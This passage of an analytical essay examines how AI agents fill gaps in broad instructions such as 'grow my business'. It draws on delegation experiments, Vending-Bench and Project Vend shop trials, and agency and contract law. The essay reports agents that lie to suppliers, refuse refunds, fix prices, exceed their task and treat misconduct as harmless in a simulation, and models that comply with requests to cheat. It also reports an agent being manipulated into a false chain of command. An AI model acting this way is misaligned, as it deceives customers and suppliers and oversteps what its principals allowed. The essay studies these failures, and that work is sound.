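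The baker's request is more like the request to find all users, which Pu and colleagues would have thrown out as a new task, than like one with a missing file name. If she says "grow my business" and doesn't mention her Sundays, the instruction still seems complete. *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (2026) points out that an agent can notice ambiguity because the competing readings are in the request, while nothing in the request shows that information is missing. An agent that waits until an instruction looks incomplete will therefore miss many of the values that matter most. It would do better to start from a general list of things people care about and check which of them its plan affects.

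Huang and colleagues recommend that users first state what an agent may do and which data it may use. This is sound advice for limits the baker can think of in advance, but she may think of some only after the agent has crossed them.

### A dial between accuracy and profit

Some people leave an instruction vague because it suits them. *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) reports 13 experiments on what people ask agents to do when cheating pays. In the main task, participants rolled a die in private ten times and earned 1 cent for reporting a one, 2 cents for a two, and so on. Honest reports would earn 35 cents on average, and reporting ten sixes would earn 60.

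Some participants reported the rolls themselves. Others handed the reporting to a program, which they instructed in one of three ways:

| Who reported | How the participant gave instructions | Share who were honest |
|---|---|---|
| The participant | No instructions | About 95% |
| A program following rules | Stated which number to report for each roll | About 75% |
| A program learning from examples | Chose honest, partly dishonest or fully dishonest examples | About 50% |
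| A program pursuing a goal | Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | 12–16% |

The results were much the same whether participants had to use the program or could choose to. Köbis and colleagues think people avoid cheating partly because they don't want to see themselves as dishonest. Someone can turn a dial towards profit without ever saying that a two should become a six, which they would have to spell out if they wrote a rule. Turning the dial by one notch may not mean much, but the pattern also held when the researchers compared the reported numbers instead of sorting people into groups.

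This makes it harder for the agent to infer values from an instruction. Suppose the baker tells her agent to maximise profit, and it could post false reviews of a rival. She might be horrified, or she might be hoping that it will do something like this without telling her. Her instruction is the same in both cases. An agent that learned her values from the vague goals she sets might mistake what she is willing to overlook for what she wants.

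The vagueness of the instruction may not be the only cause, though. The dial let participants trade accuracy for profit directly, which "grow my business" does not. In another experiment, participants wrote their instructions in ordinary language, and only about 25% asked for any cheating by their own account (40% according to independent raters), roughly the same share as with rules. They didn't ask machines to cheat more than they asked people to, but in a similar experiment about declaring income for tax, they asked machines to cheat slightly more.

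The agents' behavior varied much more than the requests did. When participants asked for full cheating on the die rolls, GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied 98% of the time and Llama 3.3 79%. In the tax experiment, where cheating took money from the Red Cross, the models complied with about 60% of such requests. Human agents complied with about 25% to 40% of these requests across the two tasks, even though refusing cost them money. All four models are old, and current ones may behave differently.

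Köbis and colleagues then added warnings. A general reminder about fairness and integrity was less effective than an outright ban on misreporting die rolls, and the ban worked best at the end of the user's message rather than in the developer's background instructions. The warnings usually reduced cheating but didn't eliminate it. GPT-4, the oldest of the four models, was the easiest to restrain. Instructions to these models therefore had to forbid the specific act, not just name the value at stake, and it is hard to predict which acts to forbid when a task is open-ended.

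### The same goal in different people's words

People who know exactly what they want may still fail to convey it to an agent. In *Agentic Interactions* (2026), Imas, Lee and Misra had each participant write instructions for two AI agents, a buyer and a seller, for negotiations over a used Toyota. The seller could trade the car in elsewhere for $18,000, and the buyer could get one from a dealer for $22,000, so any deal between those prices divided $4,000 between them. Participants could test their instructions as often as they liked and earned a bonus that depended on how much their agents gained.

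The researchers chose this design to give everyone the same goal, so differences in taste or attitude to risk shouldn't have affected the results. Yet the personal characteristics of the people who wrote the instructions explained about 17% of the variation in what their agents achieved, although the agents had no information about them. Gender and personality helped to predict the outcome, sometimes in the opposite direction from negotiations between people. The results varied at least as much as when people negotiated for themselves, and using better models made little difference.

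Imas and colleagues call the ability to make an agent pursue one's own objective *machine fluency*. They use *specification hazard* for the problem that instructions, like contracts, can't cover every situation, and an AI agent fills the gaps by following an objective that nobody can inspect. An employer who worries about a human manager's motives can offer the manager a share of the profits, but money doesn't motivate an AI agent. Imas and colleagues therefore expect results to depend less on incentives and more on whether the agent is aligned.

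Two bakers with the same tradeoff rates could therefore get different service from the same agent because one writes better instructions. The car negotiation involved only money, and participants were told to want as much of it as possible. A baker who has to describe how she weighs money against health and reputation has more chances to make a mistake. An agent that interviewed the bakers might reduce the difference in service, since they could answer its questions instead of having to anticipate them.

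### Longer briefs for AI than for colleagues

People who already give agents long tasks seem to expect these problems. In *Compass vs Railway Tracks*, Petridis, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked 16 professionals to choose a project that would take several months and write two briefs for it, one for a human colleague and one for an AI, with 20 minutes for each. The briefs for the AI averaged 346 words, and those for the colleague averaged 175.

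Participants wrote more for the AI than for colleagues, but the extra words were mostly about procedure and didn't necessarily tell it more about what they valued. All 16 prescribed the AI's outputs in detail, and half listed the sources it should use. Many also told it when to stop and report, because they expected it to "steamroll right ahead". The briefs for colleagues put more emphasis on why the project mattered and left the method up to them.

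One participant worried that an AI told to "use a database" would choose a powerful one that was very hard to maintain, while a colleague would see that the project needed something simple. Naming the database would settle that choice, but telling the agent that he cared more about easy maintenance than about power would also help with the next ten choices, including ones he hadn't foreseen. A list of instructions may be all an agent needs for a bounded task. As tasks grow longer and more open-ended, knowing roughly how much of one thing a person would give up for another should become more useful relative to another instruction.

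All 16 participants worked at the researchers' own institution and used AI heavily. Nobody ran the briefs, so the study doesn't show that the longer ones would have produced better work. Participants said they would prefer an AI that questioned their goals before starting. Petridis and colleagues suggest that agents should show users a rough draft of the result, do a quick test run of the whole task, and decide for themselves when to check in.

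### Withholding values instead of facts

In *LHAW*, the simulated user has the deleted text and can repeat it when the agent asks. Pu and colleagues deliberately excluded requests with several valid interpretations, among which they count questions about preferences. Success on their tasks therefore shows that an agent can get a fact from someone who knows it. But if the agent asks the baker how much profit would make up for losing her Sundays, she may not already know and may have to work it out. UserBench, which Pu and colleagues mention, comes closer to testing this because its simulated users start with vague goals and reveal their preferences gradually, but they describe its tasks as short.

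Open-ended work is also harder to grade. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026) notes that when agents write research reports, their answers are hard to verify. A test can check whether the baker's flour arrived, but only she can judge whether a year's growth was worth what she gave up for it.

These experiments were also far shorter than the baker's mandates. Huang and colleagues stopped each run after five minutes, and Gulati and colleagues' longest tasks took about 120 actions. Researchers have varied the number of missing items, the kind of gap and when the answer arrives. Huang and colleagues also describe UnderSpecBench, which varies how clear the user's intent is, how certain the target is and how much the agent may do. But *LHAW*, *AM-Bench* and *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* don't lengthen a task while leaving out the same information. Their longer and shorter tasks involve different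 kinds of work, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of length.

A simulated bakery could separate the two. Researchers could give the simulated owner definite tradeoff rates, including a price for her time that rises with her hours, and run the same agent four times:

| | Agent knows the owner's rates | Agent doesn't know them |
|---|---|---|
| Runs the bakery for one week | A | B |
| Runs the bakery for one year | C | D |

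If the agent did worse in D than in C, and by more than it did worse in B than in A, even as a share of what was at stake, the longer task would have increased the need for value knowledge. If C was as bad as D, the agent would be poor at long tasks, and knowing more about the owner wouldn't help. Repeating the test with a list of permitted changes would show how much of the effect came from the task's breadth instead of its length.

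Such a test would still assume that the owner has exact rates and keeps them all year. In the one-week versions, a real baker could replace the simulated one, and the researchers could ask her afterwards which of the agent's choices she would have made herself. In the longer versions, they would have to wait a year for her answer, and her values might have changed by then.

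## Observations of agents running a business

Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents by having them run businesses, has built a simulation in which an agent manages a vending machine for a year. It has also put agents in charge of real shops. Hardly any of this work varies one factor at a time, so it can't isolate how much more an agent must know about a person's values when a task is longer. It does show what agents choose when somebody tells them to make money and leaves them to make hundreds of decisions.

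### A vending machine, $500 and a year

In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, a model starts with $500 and a vending machine in San Francisco. It finds suppliers online, negotiates with them by email, moves stock from a storeroom to the machine and sets prices. Sales depend on the price, the weather, the season and the day of the week. Some suppliers try to cheat the agent, some deliveries arrive late, and unhappy customers ask for refunds. The machine costs $2 a day, and the run ends early if the agent fails to pay for more than ten days in a row. A full year takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages.

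The score is the money in the agent's account at the end. Andon Labs tells the agent that it will be "judged solely on your bank account balance" and to do "whatever it takes" to maximise that balance. It also warns the agent to expect no help from the company that owns the machine. An owner who meant these instructions literally would give up any amount of goodwill for one more dollar, and wouldn't value goodwill even as a source of later profit, because profits after the last day don't count.

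In a second version, the Arena, several agents run machines at the same location. They can email, trade with and pay each other, but each agent's score is its own balance.

The balances are still far below what a skilled person might earn. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, cites Andon Labs' estimate that a strong human strategy could make about $63,000 in the year. The best model so far, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, has averaged $15,515.

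### Unpaid refunds and a price for bottled water

Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model from early 2026, averaged $8,018, compared with about $5,500 for Google's Gemini 3 Pro. Andon Labs found that Opus 4.6 misbehaved more often than earlier models. According to the business magazine Inc., it lied to suppliers and offered one customer a $3.50 refund, then decided not to pay. Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits* describes how it organised a price agreement in the Arena that raised bottled water to $3. It also steered rivals towards expensive suppliers, denied this months later, and sold chocolate bars at a large markup to rivals that badly needed stock.

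Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Opus 4.8 behaved better than recent Claude models but earned less. It reports no instances of the deception or power-seeking seen in those models. Opus 4.8 still fixed prices, though less often than they did. In one case, it agreed on prices with its rivals and raised the prices of its main drinks by about 34%.

Honesty doesn't seem to explain Opus 4.8's lower earnings. It sent about thirty times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers as Opus 4.7, accepted prices about twice as high, and often left the machine mostly empty. It did much better when Andon Labs had it reason less, perhaps because it then had to condense its memory less often.

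Claude Fable 5 went back to some of the old behaviour. In Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026), it played five Arena games against Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 and was the only model to propose price-fixing. Opus 4.8 accepted such proposals, but GPT-5.5 never did. In other business simulations, Fable 5 formed price cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. If the two models were equally prone to collude, a gap at least that large would still arise by chance about one time in ten. Fable 5 also planned to make a rival dependent on it for stock so that it could control the rival's prices. It still finished behind both other models in the Arena.

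### Eleven broken truces

Claude Opus 5 averaged $11,182 when it ran a machine alone, a record at the time, but its Arena games against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 attracted more attention. According to the business magazine Inc. Russia, GPT-5.6 Sol persuaded the others to charge at least $2.15 for drinks that cost them $1.50 a bottle, then cut its own price to $2.14. Opus 5's water sales fell to zero overnight, so the next day it charged $2.14 as well. GPT-5.6 Sol reported Opus 5 to the management and asked for a fine or disqualification.

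Management answered every report with the same automatic reply and never intervened, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026). Across all the games, Opus 5 broke 11 truces with rivals, GPT-5.6 Sol broke 2 and Kimi K3 broke 1.

Those counts are a poor measure of harm, because an agent that breaks a price-fixing agreement lowers prices for customers. An owner would object to the agreement or to the breach, depending on whether they cared most about fair prices or about keeping promises. Either kind of owner would probably object to an agent that, like Opus 5, made agreements it planned to break.

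The refunds are easier to judge. Over six Arena games, Opus 5 refunded customers a total of $8.54. GPT-5.6 Sol refunded $655, or about $109 a game, and still won. The technology news service TechFeed reports final balances of about $7,400 for GPT-5.6 Sol and about $7,000 for Opus 5, so refunds cost the winner roughly 1.5% of its balance. The two agents may not have received the same complaints, but most owners would think 1.5% a small price for treating customers properly. Opus 5 never took an owner's view into account. In one game it reasoned that ignoring refund emails would save money and effort, with no clear penalty.

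Opus 5 also went beyond its task, which was to run one machine. It planned to install a second and began selling goods wholesale to its rivals, offering discounts to those that kept their retail prices where it wanted them. A baker who asked for growth might welcome a wholesale business or be appalled by it. Developers' rules on scope cover this kind of expansion.

### The most and least profitable honest models

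Conduct has kept changing from one model to the next. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) covers three models that the company tested in September. Opus 5.5 thought about colluding with rivals roughly thirty times and decided against it every time. But it invented prices when bargaining and refused refunds. In one run, it was paying $1.35 for a can of soda but told a new supplier that it paid $1.00, and the supplier matched the false price.

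GPT-6 Sol was the first GPT model Andon Labs had caught lying to suppliers. It also kept goods it had never paid for and sold stock it had promised to withdraw. xAI's Grok 4.7 lied to suppliers and rivals. When a supplier accidentally sent the same shipment twice, Grok kept quiet and wrote in its notes that doing so was its policy.

Models often misremember prices, so Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the model had the true figure in front of it or its reasoning shows that it made the number up. By that standard, the models compare as follows when each runs a machine alone:

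| Model | Average final balance | Lied to suppliers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | No |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | Yes |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | Yes |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | Yes |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | Yes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $8,018 | Yes |
| GPT-5.5 | $7,524 | No |

The honest models come first and last, so an agent evidently doesn't have to lie to do well. The table can't show whether lying helps, because the models also differ in skill. Opus 5.5 might have earned less than $9,235 without its false quotes, and GPT-6 Astra might have earned more if it had given false quotes.

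An agent would also need to know something about its particular owner to decide which of these tactics to use. Some shopkeepers consider bluffing a wholesaler part of the trade but would never withhold a refund they owed a customer, while others would be ashamed to do either. The simulated owner has no opinion on either tactic, so the test can't show whether an agent would have tried to find out what its owner thought.

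### Obeying, playing, or ignoring what nobody mentioned

An agent that cheats after being told to do "whatever it takes" may be doing what it thinks its principal wants. An employee whose boss said the same thing, and promised to look only at the bank balance, might also conclude that they didn't have to pay refunds. If so, the agent is intent-aligned but was given a bad instruction. But the wording can't be the whole cause, because models given the same task have behaved very differently. GPT-6 Astra never lied, and Opus 5.5 turned down one profitable kind of misconduct while engaging in another. Still, some models may take the wording more literally than others.

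The agents may also have thought that nobody could get hurt. Andon Labs notes that Opus 4.8 was often aware that it was in a simulation, and Fable 5 reasoned that it could skip a payment because the customers were "part of the simulation anyway". Such agents might behave differently in a real business. According to Inc. Russia, Andon Labs' co-founder Lukas Petersson accepts that the setting is artificial but doesn't think this justifies dismissing the results. He argues that people usually know the difference between a game and real life, but nobody has yet shown that current models do.

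The agents may instead give no weight to anything their instructions leave out. The score omits refunds, honest quotes and fair competition, and the omitted-attribute theorem predicts what happens to such things when an agent maximises what the score includes. Opus 4.8 declined to collude, seemingly for fear of punishment, whereas the older Claude Sonnet 4.5 had written that integrity mattered more than short-term gains. But Fable 5 refused to commit insurance fraud even when Andon Labs tried to make it do so, and a completely indifferent agent would not have refused. Andon Labs speculates that Fable 5 avoids misconduct that others could easily detect, rather than the misconduct that does the most harm.

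A less likely cause is that the models didn't know what people in general value. Fable 5 called price-fixing "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation", but later in the same run considered presenting it as "market stabilization". Opus 5 recognised that price-fixing could break American competition law, then proposed price floors anyway.

A test with real customers helps show whether the agents were only treating the task as a game. For Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026), researchers gave each of seven models $300 and a computer for 72 hours and told it to "make as much money as possible". Qwen 3.8 sent so many emails that service providers blocked them, so it began sending invoices instead, and billed strangers more than $12,000 for work it had not done. The researchers cancelled the invoices immediately. Grok 4.5 collected about 780 job seekers' addresses from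 an online forum and sent them unwanted messages. Almost every agent spent most of its time asleep, including one that slept for more than 40 hours in a row, and together they earned nothing.

The strangers were real, so the misconduct isn't confined to simulations. However, the agents may still have suspected a test, and the researchers had no comparison group with a gentler instruction. A better experiment would change the wording and the setting separately:

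| Change to the test | If agents obey the wording | If they think it is a game | If they ignore unstated values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for a profit, without "whatever it takes" or "judged solely" | Less misconduct | Little change | Little change |
| Convince them that the customers are real | Little change | Less misconduct | Little change |

If the agent still misbehaved after both changes, the most likely of the three explanations would be that it is indifferent to values the owner hasn't stated. Researchers could then ask a fresh copy of the model which of the agent's acts the owner would object to. If the copy identified them accurately, that would mean the agent had this knowledge and didn't use it.

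Adding a rule such as "pay every valid refund" would not show which explanation is right, because an obedient agent, one that treats the task as a game and an indifferent one might all follow it. The rule could still be worth adding, since TechRepublic reports that in another test, the Manager Coercion Benchmark, a clear instruction not to coerce reduced the worst behaviour across the models tested.

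### A shopkeeper that gave away tungsten cubes

Agents in real shops have also been too generous. Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes how Claude Sonnet 3.7, nicknamed Claudius, ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office for about a month in 2025. The shop consisted of a refrigerator, some baskets and a tablet for payment. Anthropic and Andon Labs told Claudius to make a profit by stocking popular products, and warned it that a balance below zero meant bankruptcy. Claudius chose the stock, set prices and talked on Slack with customers, who were Anthropic employees. Andon Labs staff did the physical work.

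The employees immediately tried to make the agent misbehave. It refused to sell harmful items, but customers talked it into a lot of discounts, and it gave away goods ranging from a bag of crisps to a tungsten cube. It bought many metal cubes because employees enjoyed ordering them, then sold them for less than it had paid, and the shop lost money overall.

One employee asked Claudius why it gave Anthropic staff a 25% discount when they made up 99% of its customers. Claudius said this was a good point and announced that it would end discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

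To separate failures of competence from failures of value knowledge, it helps to ask whether the agent would have acted differently if it had known more about what its principal wanted but had been no more skilful. For most of Claudius's mistakes, the answer is no:

| What Claudius did | What it lacked |
|---|---|
| Told customers to pay into an account that it had imagined | A correct fact |
| Quoted prices for metal cubes without checking their cost | A correct fact, and the habit of checking |
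| Passed up $100 for a six-pack of soft drinks that cost $15 | Business sense |
| Sold Coke Zero for $3 beside a fridge where it was free, even after a customer pointed this out | Business sense |
| Gave discounts and free goods to anyone who pressed it | Perhaps how much profit to give up to please a customer |

The last row is harder to classify. Anthropic already gave its staff free drinks, so it might have been content to subsidise their snacks too. An agent that knew this could reasonably have sold at cost, but nobody had told Claudius so, and its stated task was to make a profit. When an employee reminded it of that task, it agreed and then went back to giving discounts, so the problem was probably not a lack of information. Claudius was in effect treating each customer as its principal. Anthropic suspects that training the model to be helpful had made it too willing to grant customers'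 requests.

Some failures had nothing to do with business or values. Claudius described a conversation with an Andon Labs employee who didn't exist, then claimed to be a person in a blue blazer who would deliver orders by hand. Anthropic doesn't know what caused this.

### More tools, a manager and a checklist

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes the second phase, which used newer models, Claude Sonnet 4 and later 4.5. Claudius now had a database of customers and orders, a browser for comparing suppliers, and an inventory that always showed what it had paid for each item. It could also collect money before placing an order. The business spread to New York and London, and weeks with a loss largely disappeared.

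Anthropic considers procedures among the most useful changes. When someone requested a new product, the researchers had Claudius check the price and delivery time before replying. Customers got higher prices and longer waits, but Claudius could keep its promises more often. With this checklist, the researchers chose later reliability over pleasing the customer right away, so Claudius no longer had to make that choice with every request.

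Claudius, the agent running the shop, also had a manager, a second agent called Seymour Cash, which set sales targets and approved financial decisions. Under Seymour Cash, discounts fell by about 80%, and Claudius gave away half as many items. But Seymour Cash approved about eight requests for lenient treatment of customers for every one it refused. It tripled refunds and doubled store credit, both of which lost the shop all the revenue from a sale. Anthropic thinks the business may have become profitable in spite of its manager.

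Seymour Cash was built on the same model as Claudius and shared many of its blind spots. A numerical target also didn't settle how to weigh profit against customer satisfaction, since an agent that may not give a discount can still please the customer with a refund. A baker who hired one agent to supervise another could have the same problem if neither knew how much a satisfied customer was worth to her. Adding an agent with a different job worked better. "Clothius" designed and ordered custom T-shirts and other merchandise, which left Claudius to concentrate on food and drink. Many of these items made a decent profit.

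Even with better tools, the agents often needed someone to stop them. An employee proposed a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance, and Claudius and Seymour Cash were ready to agree until a colleague told them that a 1958 American law forbids such contracts. After a report of shoplifting, Claudius tried to hire an employee as a security guard, which it had no authority to do, for $10 an hour, below California's minimum wage. An employee also convinced it that a colleague called Mihir had been elected chief executive of the business, and the researchers had to take back control.

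The mistakes over the onion contract and the wage came mostly from gaps in legal knowledge. In the false election, Claudius instead lost track of whose wishes it was supposed to follow. Even detailed knowledge of the baker's tradeoff rates does not help an agent once a customer has persuaded it that he owns the bakery.

Anthropic later let reporters at the *Wall Street Journal* test both versions of the setup in their newsroom. According to Futurism, the agent started with $1,000 and ruined the business by buying a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish. The reporters were trying to get free goods, so the test is better evidence of how easily people can manipulate such an agent than of how it would treat ordinary customers.

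### A store with a three-year lease

Andon Labs opened Andon Market, a store in San Francisco, with a three-year lease and a budget of $100,000. An AI agent called Luna runs the store with a broad mandate to make a profit. Luna chooses the stock, sets the opening hours, hires staff and decides how openly to tell people that they are dealing with an AI.

Each of these decisions affects things people value that running a vending machine hardly affects. Longer hours may raise sales but take up employees' evenings. Telling job applicants that their manager is an AI may put some of them off, but hiding it would withhold something many would want to know before accepting. An instruction to make a profit doesn't specify how Luna should weigh either trade-off. Luna could follow a standard that applies to any employer, such as telling applicants the truth, without learning how much Andon Labs values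 candour.

In 2026, Luna, an AI agent running a store, recommended dismissing a worker. If the dismissal were a mistake, most of the loss would fall on the worker, who isn't Luna's principal, because a job is harder to replace than an employee. Since Luna recommended the dismissal rather than carrying it out, a person could weigh that loss before deciding.

People also made some of the largest choices before Luna began work. They chose to open a shop in one of the most expensive cities in the United States and to commit to it for three years. The hardest decision for the baker's agent was whether to sign a lease on a second shop, but Luna started with a signed lease and a limit on how much it could lose.

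Andon Labs has tried a second agent, Mona, in a physical business. Distill Intelligence's *andon labs*, a summary of the company's work, reports that Mona made 44,000 Swedish kronor in sales and took a loss on one event to gain exposure. If exposure matters only because it brings in customers, Mona needed a good forecast rather than a better understanding of its principal. But a company that runs shops to learn about AI may value publicity for its own sake, and Mona could not infer from a profit target how much to spend on it.

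### Who settled each tradeoff

| Case | Tradeoff | Who settled it |
|---|---|---|
| Vending machine, alone | Money or refunds and honest quotes | Andon Labs gave conduct no value in the score, and each model chose how to behave |
| Arena | Higher prices or fair competition | The agents, because the management never acted |
| Bottleneck Labs' businesses | Possible income or strangers' time and money | The agents, until email providers blocked them and researchers cancelled the invoices |
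| Claudius, first phase | Profit or a pleased customer | Claudius, usually in favour of whoever was asking |
| Claudius, second phase | A quick, cheap offer or a reliable one | Researchers, with a required procedure |
| Claudius, second phase | Spending on stock or keeping the cash | Claudius proposed purchases, and a person checked them |
| Andon Market | Three years' rent or the freedom to leave | People, before Luna started |
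| Andon Market | The store's interests or an employee's job | Luna recommended a dismissal and left room for a person to decide |
| Mona's event | Money now or publicity | Mona |

In the real shops, people tended to keep the choices that were expensive or hard to undo, and left the agents many small ones about prices, discounts and customers. This limits how much an agent can lose in any one decision by not knowing its principal's values. It does less to prevent small, recurring losses, such as those from Claudius's discounts, each of which would have seemed too small to discuss. The inventory display and the price check dealt with many of those losses without requiring Claudius to learn more about Anthropic's values.

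## Legal and developer rules that limit a broad mandate

People who put AI agents in charge of real shops mostly kept control of the leases and let the agents set prices. Lawyers have worked on similar divisions of power for centuries, because merchants needed someone to trade for them abroad and sick people needed someone to pay their bills. Hardly any of these merchants and patients wrote down everything they valued before giving someone else the power to act for them.

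### What a manager may take "grow my business" to mean

Much of US law on agents comes from court decisions, which the American Law Institute, an organisation of judges, lawyers and scholars, summarised in its *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006). The Restatement isn't a statute, but courts often follow it. Under section 2.02, an agent may do what the principal has explicitly or implicitly asked for, and whatever is necessary or incidental to the principal's objectives, as the agent reasonably understands them when deciding how to act.

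If the agent knows what the principal meant, he must follow that meaning, even if she worded it oddly. Otherwise he must interpret her words as a reasonable person in his position would, given the circumstances and his duty of loyalty. A manager who has heard the baker use "grow" for ten years to mean "earn more" must aim for profit. A new manager who aims for more customers has probably acted within his authority.

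The agent's understanding must be reasonable when it acts, not only when it receives the instruction. Suppose the baker gives her instruction in January and hurts her back in June. By July, a manager who knows about the injury can't reasonably believe that she wants a plan with 80-hour weeks, even if she hasn't changed the instruction.

A broad instruction doesn't authorize every act that might serve it. The Restatement's commentary warns agents to doubt whether a principal wanted incidental acts with major legal consequences, such as pledging her property as security. If the baker told a manager to "grow my business", he could probably hire a Saturday assistant, but he should ask before borrowing against her house.

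An agent can meet this standard by taking care, even if he turns out to be wrong. If a manager reasonably concludes that the baker would welcome Sunday opening and she turns out to hate it, he hasn't exceeded his authority, and she bears the loss. The law therefore allows agents to act with partial knowledge of what their principals value, but leaves the principals with some of the resulting losses.

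### Fifty euros for a niece

A *power of attorney* is a document in which one person, the principal, authorises another, the agent, to act for her. Many US states have adopted the *Uniform Power of Attorney Act*, a model statute from 2006 under which a principal can hand over control of all her property in a few lines. Under Section 201, however, the agent needs express permission in the document to make gifts, change who will receive the principal's insurance or retirement money when she dies, create or alter a trust, or pass the agent's authority to someone else.

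An agent with a general power may sell the principal's business or mortgage her house but may not give her niece €50, so the acts withheld from the agent aren't simply the largest ones. Market prices may explain the difference. Anyone can compare the sale price of a shop with other offers, but whether €50 is too much or too little for a niece depends almost entirely on how the principal feels about her. The Act seems to withhold many of the decisions for which general knowledge is least useful.

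For the mortgage, the principal has to rely instead on Section 114 of the Act, which requires the agent to follow her reasonable expectations as far as he actually knows them, and otherwise to act in her best interest. As in the Restatement, the agent uses specific knowledge of her if he has it and a general standard if he doesn't.

Under the Restatement, a principal can also generally end an agent's authority by telling the agent, even if she promised not to, although she may owe damages for breaking the promise. If the baker told a human agent never to sell to a supermarket chain, even if she later asked him to, she could still withdraw that instruction. Parfit's young nobleman would therefore have needed a stronger legal device to bind his later self.

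Revoking an agent's authority doesn't cancel a lease the agent has already signed. The principal will also revoke it only if she knows what the agent is doing, so the law also requires agents to report important facts and keep accounts. Under the Uniform Act, a power of attorney normally continues after the principal loses the capacity to make decisions, even though she can then no longer revoke it herself.

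### Predicting what a patient would have chosen

Under the medical standard of *substituted judgment*, a surrogate, usually a close relative, decides for a patient who can no longer answer questions, choosing the treatment the patient would have chosen. American doctors generally use this standard when the patient's recorded wishes don't cover the case. If nobody can tell what the patient would have wanted, they go by the patient's best interests.

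*The Accuracy of Surrogate Decision Makers* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2006) combined 16 studies covering 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates. The surrogates tried to predict which treatments the patients had said they would want in imagined situations, and were right 68% of the time. They did no better when the patient had chosen them or had discussed treatment with them beforehand.

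Patients may cause some of these errors themselves, because their answers to such questions vary. If each patient had a settled wish but misreported it 10% of the time, a relative who knew that wish perfectly would match 90% of the answers. Misreporting at that rate would explain at most 10 of the 32 percentage points by which surrogates fell short, leaving most of the gap even among people who had known the patient for decades.

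Researchers have since looked for better ways to predict what patients want. In 2007, Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler reported that a simple rule based on surveys of what most people want predicted patients' wishes about as well as relatives did. Annette Rid and David Wendler later proposed a *patient preference predictor*, which would estimate a patient's wishes from those of people with similar characteristics. Brian Earp and colleagues (2024) suggested training a language model on the patient's own writing and past decisions to make the prediction personal. They argued that this was feasible but did not test it on patients.

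Critics object that a correct prediction may still fail to respect a patient if it ignores her reasons. Many patients also want their families to decide for them, even knowing that their families might choose differently than they would. That gives a husband a claim to decide that doesn't depend on how well he predicts his wife's choice. An AI agent has no such claim, so it has less excuse for guessing, and it can usually ask the baker, who unlike the patient is able to answer.

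### A contract to move boxes, and a vase in the way

Economists call an agreement that specifies the right act and reward for every possible situation a *complete contingent contract*. People hardly ever write one. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) gives the example of a promise to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200. Neither side means this seemingly complete promise to apply if a hurricane destroys the crop or the peas arrive rotten.

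They list several reasons for such gaps. People can't think of every situation, and writing down the ones they can think of takes time. Courts can't enforce a term if nobody can verify whether someone kept it. People also leave gaps on purpose because they expect to know more later and plan to renegotiate. The baker has all these reasons to say only "grow my business".

Suppose an employer pays a worker for each box she carries across a room. A vase later appears in her path. Her contract doesn't mention vases, but she walks around the vase because she knows that her employer could charge her for the damage or fire her, and that she would feel ashamed. A robot rewarded only for each box it carries would knock the vase over. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that the worker's contract works only because courts and social norms supply *implied terms*, which both sides take for granted.

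An agent can't get these terms from a fixed list of norms. If the boxes hold medical supplies for injured people, the worker should probably let the vase break, unless it is sacred to the people who need the supplies. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield therefore propose building AI that can predict which acts a community would condemn in a given setting. They see this as a different research problem from learning an individual's preferences, because norms emerge from how a group behaves and don't reduce to what each member wants.

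The baker's community disapproves of unpaid refunds and false reviews, so an agent that could read its norms would avoid both without asking her. But the community has no view on whether she should work on Sundays, so implied terms, like role standards, leave that choice open.

Another approach from the economics of contracts is to sell the firm to the agent. A manager who owns the bakery bears the full consequences of his decisions, so nobody has to specify them. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield point out that the equivalent for a robot is to give it the human's true utility function, which comes close to requiring her global value structure. Designers can instead give the robot some information about wider results. They can also put less weight on rewarding the measurable part of the job, such as the bakery's profit, as schools do when they pay teachers a salary instead of a bonus for test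 scores.

### Who fills the gaps for software

The Restatement's commentary treats computer programs as tools of the people who use them, not as agents in the legal sense. The baker can't sue her AI agent, and it has no wages to lose. A court can still fill gaps in her contract with the company that supplies the agent, and hold her to what the agent tells her customers. In 2024, a tribunal in British Columbia made Air Canada compensate a passenger whom its website chatbot had misinformed about fares. Such rulings give companies and users a reason to control their agents, but they don't by themselves make an agent avoid harm that its instructions don't mention, such as knocking over a vase in its path.

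Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield think that external penalties would be hard to transfer to AI, and suggest building in something like a conscience. The agent would count it as a loss whenever it predicted that people would judge its action wrongful. An agent that predicted only the criticism it would receive could learn to avoid only misconduct that others could easily detect, as Andon Labs suspected of Fable 5, so the agent would have to predict what people would think if they knew everything it had done.

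*Societal Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (Stańczak, Meade and colleagues, 2025) applies the same analysis to language models. Models learn many norms from their training text but can apply them in the wrong place, for example by suggesting a bar to someone in a place where alcohol is prohibited. Stańczak and colleagues also doubt that developers can settle everything in one stage of training, and want the people affected to help fill the gaps.

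Developers now fill many of these gaps with documents that describe how their models should behave. Because developers use these documents in training, the documents are closer to a professional education than to a contract.

### Two documents and one bakery

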